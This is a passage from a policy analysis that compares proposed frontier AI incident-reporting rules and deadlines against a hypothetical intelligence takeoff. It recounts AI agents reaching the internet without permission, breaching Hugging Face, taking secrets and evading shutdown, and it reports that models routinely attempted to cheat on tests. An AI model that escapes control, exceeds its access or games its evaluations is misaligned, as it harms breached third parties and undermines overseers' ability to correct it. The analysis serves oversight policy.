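If the trigger comes early and is detected quickly, either window leaves the state more than 90 days of the takeoff in which to act. In that case, incident reporting can serve the purpose described in AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which is to let governments intervene before an incident escalates into a catastrophe. Slow detection uses up about half of the time the state has to act.

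With the late trigger, 17 days of the takeoff remain after a 72-hour deadline and five after a 15-day one. The shorter window makes the report due about four years of progress sooner, compared with about six months in the early case, but most of the takeoff is already over. If the patient's injury pointed to an imminent risk of more deaths, the 24-hour rule would bring the deadline forward to day 101, by which time 62% of the progress would have happened.

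The EU's AI Office might learn of the self-copying sooner. If the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice and accepted that the Code covered this model, it would have to report the incident within five days of becoming aware of it. If the developer detected the self-copying the same day, the AI Office would know by day 45, after 12% of the progress.

A quarterly summary could also arrive before the injury, depending on when the takeoff began. If it began on 1 January 2027, New York's first summary could arrive as late as 30 April, day 119. If it began on 1 March, the first-quarter summary would still be due by 30 April, which would be day 60. But it would cover only the first 30 days of the takeoff, and only if the company had assessed the change by then.

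Both cases assume that the harm happens during the takeoff. If the copy had injured its first patient on day 125, the state laws would not have required an incident report on it before the takeoff ended, whether the reporting window was 15 days or one hour.

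## Would shorter deadlines or wider triggers give governments time to act?

Wider triggers would probably give governments more time than shorter deadlines. Companies in other industries already report within hours, so legislatures could shorten the deadlines fairly easily. But a shorter deadline makes no difference to an event that no law covers or that nobody has discovered. Several proposals from 2026 address those gaps, and one bill in Congress would make automated AI research itself a reportable event.

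### Industries that already report within hours

US nuclear plants have some of the shortest deadlines. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.72, a plant that declares an emergency must notify the commission within an hour. Other industries have a day or a few days:

| Rule | First notice due | What starts the clock | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) | 1 hour for a declared emergency; 4 or 8 hours for listed lesser events | For the one-hour notice, the declaration of the emergency | Written report within 60 days |
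| EU network security (NIS2 Directive) | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month later |
| EU personal data (GDPR) | 72 hours, where feasible | Awareness of the breach | Remaining information in phases |
| US critical infrastructure (Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022) | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Supplemental reports as new information appears |

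The US critical infrastructure duty depends on a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. All four regimes let a company send a short first notice and fill in the details later.

The nuclear rules also limit the time before the reporting clock starts. A plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments indicating one. None of the frontier AI laws sets a comparable limit.

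*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research as "security-critical", meaning that they pose extreme risks to national security. But unlike nuclear operators, who compare instrument readings with levels set in advance, AI developers have no such gauge for deception or loss of control. The proposed regime would also cover only incidents after deployment, so it would miss those involving models that a company keeps for its own research.

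### How short should the deadline be?

Early notice helps most while harm is still spreading. A software flaw that lets an AI agent into one company's systems often exists at many others, and Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn those companies.

Shortening California's window would also add little work for companies, because from January 2027 a developer covered by all three state laws will have to report most of the same events to New York and Illinois within 72 hours anyway. The window in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was also shortened, from 15 days in the June discussion draft to 72 hours in the July bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

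One objection is that early reports are often wrong. In OpenAI's July incident, an agency would have misjudged the danger if it had relied on a report filed on 19 July or 23 July. The first, filed on the day of the alert, would not have mentioned Hugging Face. In the second, OpenAI could have told officials that its staff had shut down all work with the models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

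Reporting can also take people away from containment, because the engineers who can explain an incident are usually the ones trying to stop it. In July, the agents obtained hundreds of secrets in the hours after the first alert.

Arnold and Llerena favour relaxed timelines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. They think only a small subset of severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement. Where a quick report would interfere with containment, they would require only a simple notice at first, then a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or officials ask for one.

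A two-week wait for details would have done limited damage in the incidents of 2026. The same wait would be riskier in a takeoff, when AI could make months of ordinary progress in 15 days and nobody could be sure on the first day which incidents were minor. Requiring a short notice of every reportable event within 24 hours, followed by a slower full account, would address both problems. California's law falls short of this because it allows 15 days for a brief notice and never requires a full account.

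Even a 24-hour deadline would bring reports forward by at most 14 days compared with California's window. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, which was up to 54 days.

### What a near-miss rule would have caught

OpenAI saw three warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Suppose a law had required it to report each one as a near miss, with the clock starting on the day staff noticed it:

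| Warning sign | Report due, 72-hour window | Report due, 7-day window | Report due, 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, an agent reaches the internet without permission | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 27 June, a tool flags unusual network activity | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, agents control an internal software service | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |

A trigger this wide would have produced a report 31 days before the attack, even with the 15-day window. Shortening the window to one hour under California's actual trigger would not have produced any report, because state officials decided that even the attack did not qualify.

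It is less clear that a report would have changed anything. OpenAI's own responders investigated the activity of 27 June and advised that the test could continue, and they knew the system much better than an agency would. An official who had also seen the report from May might have judged the activity differently, or might have acted on neither report.

Zaheed Kara starts with near misses in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance. The brief recommends that policymakers:

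1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable attribution of agents' actions
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which shield companies that report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry

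Better attribution would not shorten any reporting deadline, but it could shorten the time a developer takes to detect an incident. OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's announcement to work out that the agents were its own. If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI during the attack. Such an identifier might also have let Australian officials identify what had visited their Medicare portal.

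Covering incidents during training and evaluation would matter most in the EU, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Independent investigations would do more to improve the information governments get than to speed it up. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation, and that the voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face breach left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

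### Reporting whatever changes the picture of risk

Arnold and Llerena would replace the list of extreme events with a more general requirement that developers report the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. They suggest information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveals failures of safety and security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

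The test fits the purpose of reporting better than a casualty count, but it would be hard to enforce because a company could say it had expected the result. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow rulemaking powers to turn the principle into specific categories and drop those that are no longer informative. They would also keep the wide category easy to comply with and reserve today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

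OpenAI's proposal is much narrower. On 21 August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

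The monitoring duty is the only part of these proposals that directly addresses the delay in detecting incidents. Under the rule OpenAI asked for, a company would have to keep some kind of monitor running during tests like the one in July, when OpenAI had switched off its usual automated review. But the definition protects only third parties, so it would not cover an agent that deceived its own developer or took over most of the developer's research.

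Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs of the change OpenAI requested could create a "moat" protecting it from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection has limited force, since few small companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

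### The cost of too many reports

Wei and Heim point out that reports of near misses can reveal new risks, show whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate how likely an accident is. They also consider how mandatory reporting above a threshold can operate alongside voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for such a combination in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. US aviation combines the two, and pilots can voluntarily report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

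Requiring developers to report every near miss could overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Suppose eight developers each filed six reports a week, and an analyst needed two working days to assess each one. The 48 reports would require 96 working days of analysis each week, or about 19 full-time analysts. An office with five analysts would fall about 35 reports further behind every week. After two months, it would need more than five months to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The wider trigger would then slow the government's response, unless staff could pick out the urgent reports from a short summary.

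AI models misbehave often enough that wider triggers could realistically produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a law treated each attempt as a near miss, one round of testing could generate dozens of reports about already known behaviour. A severity threshold would help, as would letting companies report common kinds of misbehaviour in monthly batches.

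### A trigger for automated research

The clearest proposal to make capabilities reportable is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in June. A developer would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred. The list includes capabilities that could materially help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It also includes evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

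This is the only proposal here that would make the start of a takeoff itself reportable, even if nobody was hurt and the model disobeyed no one. The bill's near-miss clause also covers listed events that were avoided only by luck, such as when a third party happened to stop them.

However, the evidence must come from a model acting "when unprompted". The drafters may have meant that researchers had made no special effort to draw the ability out. But AI research agents act on instructions, so a company whose agents ran 90% of its experiments could argue that none had done so unprompted.

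The trigger also treats a gradual change as a single event. By Anthropic's own count, AI does 26% of the company's research, so AI arguably already accelerates research materially. Several companies might have to report as soon as the law applied to them, with no clear duty to report the much larger changes that followed. However, the bill requires supplemental reports when new material information appears, which could cover those changes if officials interpret the requirement broadly.

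A clearer rule would set several thresholds, such as AI shares of 50%, 75% and 87.5%. These correspond to speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, by the same calculation that turns a 26% share into a speed-up of about 1.35 times. A company that had to report within a week of crossing each threshold would tell the government each time its research speed roughly doubled. The calculation is crude, but the regulator needs only a rough signal. A company whose AI share rose from 10% in spring to nearly 100% by autumn would file three reports under this rule, while today it might file none.

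Checking the figure would be harder than defining it. The company decides what counts as work done by AI, and it could keep the figure low by having an employee nominally approve every experiment. An outside evaluator could compare the figure with records that are harder to manipulate, such as how many experiments agents started, how much computing power those experiments used, and how many code changes nobody reviewed. OpenAI has published how fast its use of research computing power for AI coding is growing, so companies can already measure some of this.

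Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information about "capabilities of concern" as well as vulnerabilities and threats, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which adds that it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledges that no law specifically constrains what laboratories do with the AI systems that result from recursive self-improvement, but opposes imposing standards yet because its author doubts that policymakers could design them. A reporting duty is a smaller step than a standard, since a company only has to disclose a number. A badly chosen number could still mislead officials, especially if companies learned to manipulate it.

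Moran's bill would help governments hear about a takeoff more than it would help them respond. The Commerce Department would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any other report. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries the congressman's announcement, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the cases for 48-hour notice. The bill's text doesn't guarantee 48-hour notice in such cases, because a company or an official could decide that faster research posed no imminent risk. Congress might then not hear until 37 days after the developer knew.

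The bill gives the department no power to halt a model. Its safe harbour would bar any government from using a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It keeps the familiar four kinds of critical safety incident, but those involving model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having grounds to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, or within the usual 24 hours if danger was imminent.

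The wider trigger could matter more than the shorter deadline. In the hypothetical takeoff where a model copies itself on day 40 and first injures someone on day 100, the New York and Illinois laws would require a report by day 103, after 65% of the takeoff's progress. The FRONTIER Act would require one by day 43, after 11% of the progress, if the developer noticed the copying at once. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether a brief escape qualified.

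The act would also have the government license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers continuously, including their internal use of AI. Verifiers would have access to records, systems and staff, so they could find problems that the company had missed or not admitted. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

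The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary finding and last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. The Secretary wouldn't have to notify the company first if the danger was too close to allow it. No US state law grants comparable powers.

These powers would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds as in SB 53: 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Fully automated research by obedient models probably wouldn't meet them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

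Two other features would weaken the FRONTIER Act during a software intelligence explosion. The Under Secretary could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it as training became more efficient. A bill that Senator Mark Warner published in the U.S. Senate (2026) avoids this problem by defining a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. The act would also take time to start. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to set up the reporting mechanism, and developers could wait up to a year after the first licence before hiring a verifier.

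### Anthropic's draft and the state of the bills

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but the draft's 72-hour deadline applies to outside evaluators. They would have to report any imminent risk they identified to Commerce within that time, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

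Commerce could not then stop the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger on the scale of SB 53's thresholds. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

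Requiring a court order would protect companies against a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But Commerce would have to assemble evidence first, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it act and then defend the order at a hearing. Going to court first could take days or weeks longer if the evidence was technical and incomplete.

The draft would also rule out methods the government has already used. Anthropic said US export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

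Neither House bill has become law. Moran's was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Obernolte told Saxena he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

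Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form AI legislation will take. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced state rules on incident reporting. Trahan's revision would keep any state law that protects the public better (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Companies want a single standard, but replacing state laws would stop states from updating their triggers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year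 limit on state action, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Which delays each proposal would shorten

The table compares each proposal with the current state laws. A dash marks a point that published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't settle.

| Proposal | Detection lag | Reporting window | Government's response | Automated research reportable? |
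|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's recommendations | Shorter if attribution improves | Unchanged | Better follow-up, not faster | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposals | Unchanged | Longer for many events, with a brief notice first where needed | Faster if reports reach capable agencies with investigative powers | Possibly, as unexpected information |
| OpenAI's request to California | Shorter, through required monitoring | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
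| AI Incident Reporting Act | Unchanged | 7 days: shorter than California's, longer than New York's and Illinois's | Congress informed within 48 hours or 30 days; no power to halt a model | Yes, with conditions |
| FRONTIER Act | Shorter for the largest developers, through verifiers | 72 hours | Much faster, through emergency orders | No, but quarterly summaries cover internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly shorter, through evaluators | 72 hours for evaluators; — for developers | Adds a power to halt models, but only through a court | — |

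Combining the research trigger in Moran's bill with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders would address more of the delay than any single proposal. Officials would hear when a company changed how it did research, and verifiers could check the company's figures. Officials would still need the power to act before the danger became imminent, which Trahan's revision might provide.

### The case for gathering evidence first

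Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law was meant to produce evidence for later laws, not to do the job its critics want. This evidence is meant to ease what the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote describes as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach under the name "trust but verify".

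The record partly supports this defence, because legislatures seem to be learning from one another. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53 and shortened its 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours before the act was a year old. The FRONTIER Act borrowed SB 53's definitions and dropped two of the injury conditions.

They have learned much less from the reports. GovAI notes that the public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. The Hugging Face breach, the most informative AI incident of the year, fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. A law meant to gather evidence will miss most of it if its triggers are this narrow, so defending the law as a way to gather evidence is also an argument for widening its triggers.

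If California responded to the July 2026 breach with an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after the breach. Several estimates of how long a fast takeoff would last are shorter than that. A bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house votes for it, but legislators would still have to agree on what to do.

The Carnegie writers accept that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and they treat recursive self-improvement as a separate challenge that still needs a response. Legislators would probably finish that response too late if they started preparing it only after reports showed a takeoff under way.

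A conditional rule would avoid some of the dilemma. California could decide now that a company must report its progress weekly and give evaluators access once AI does half of its research. The rule would place almost no burden on a company until it crossed that threshold, and legislators could revise it in the meantime.
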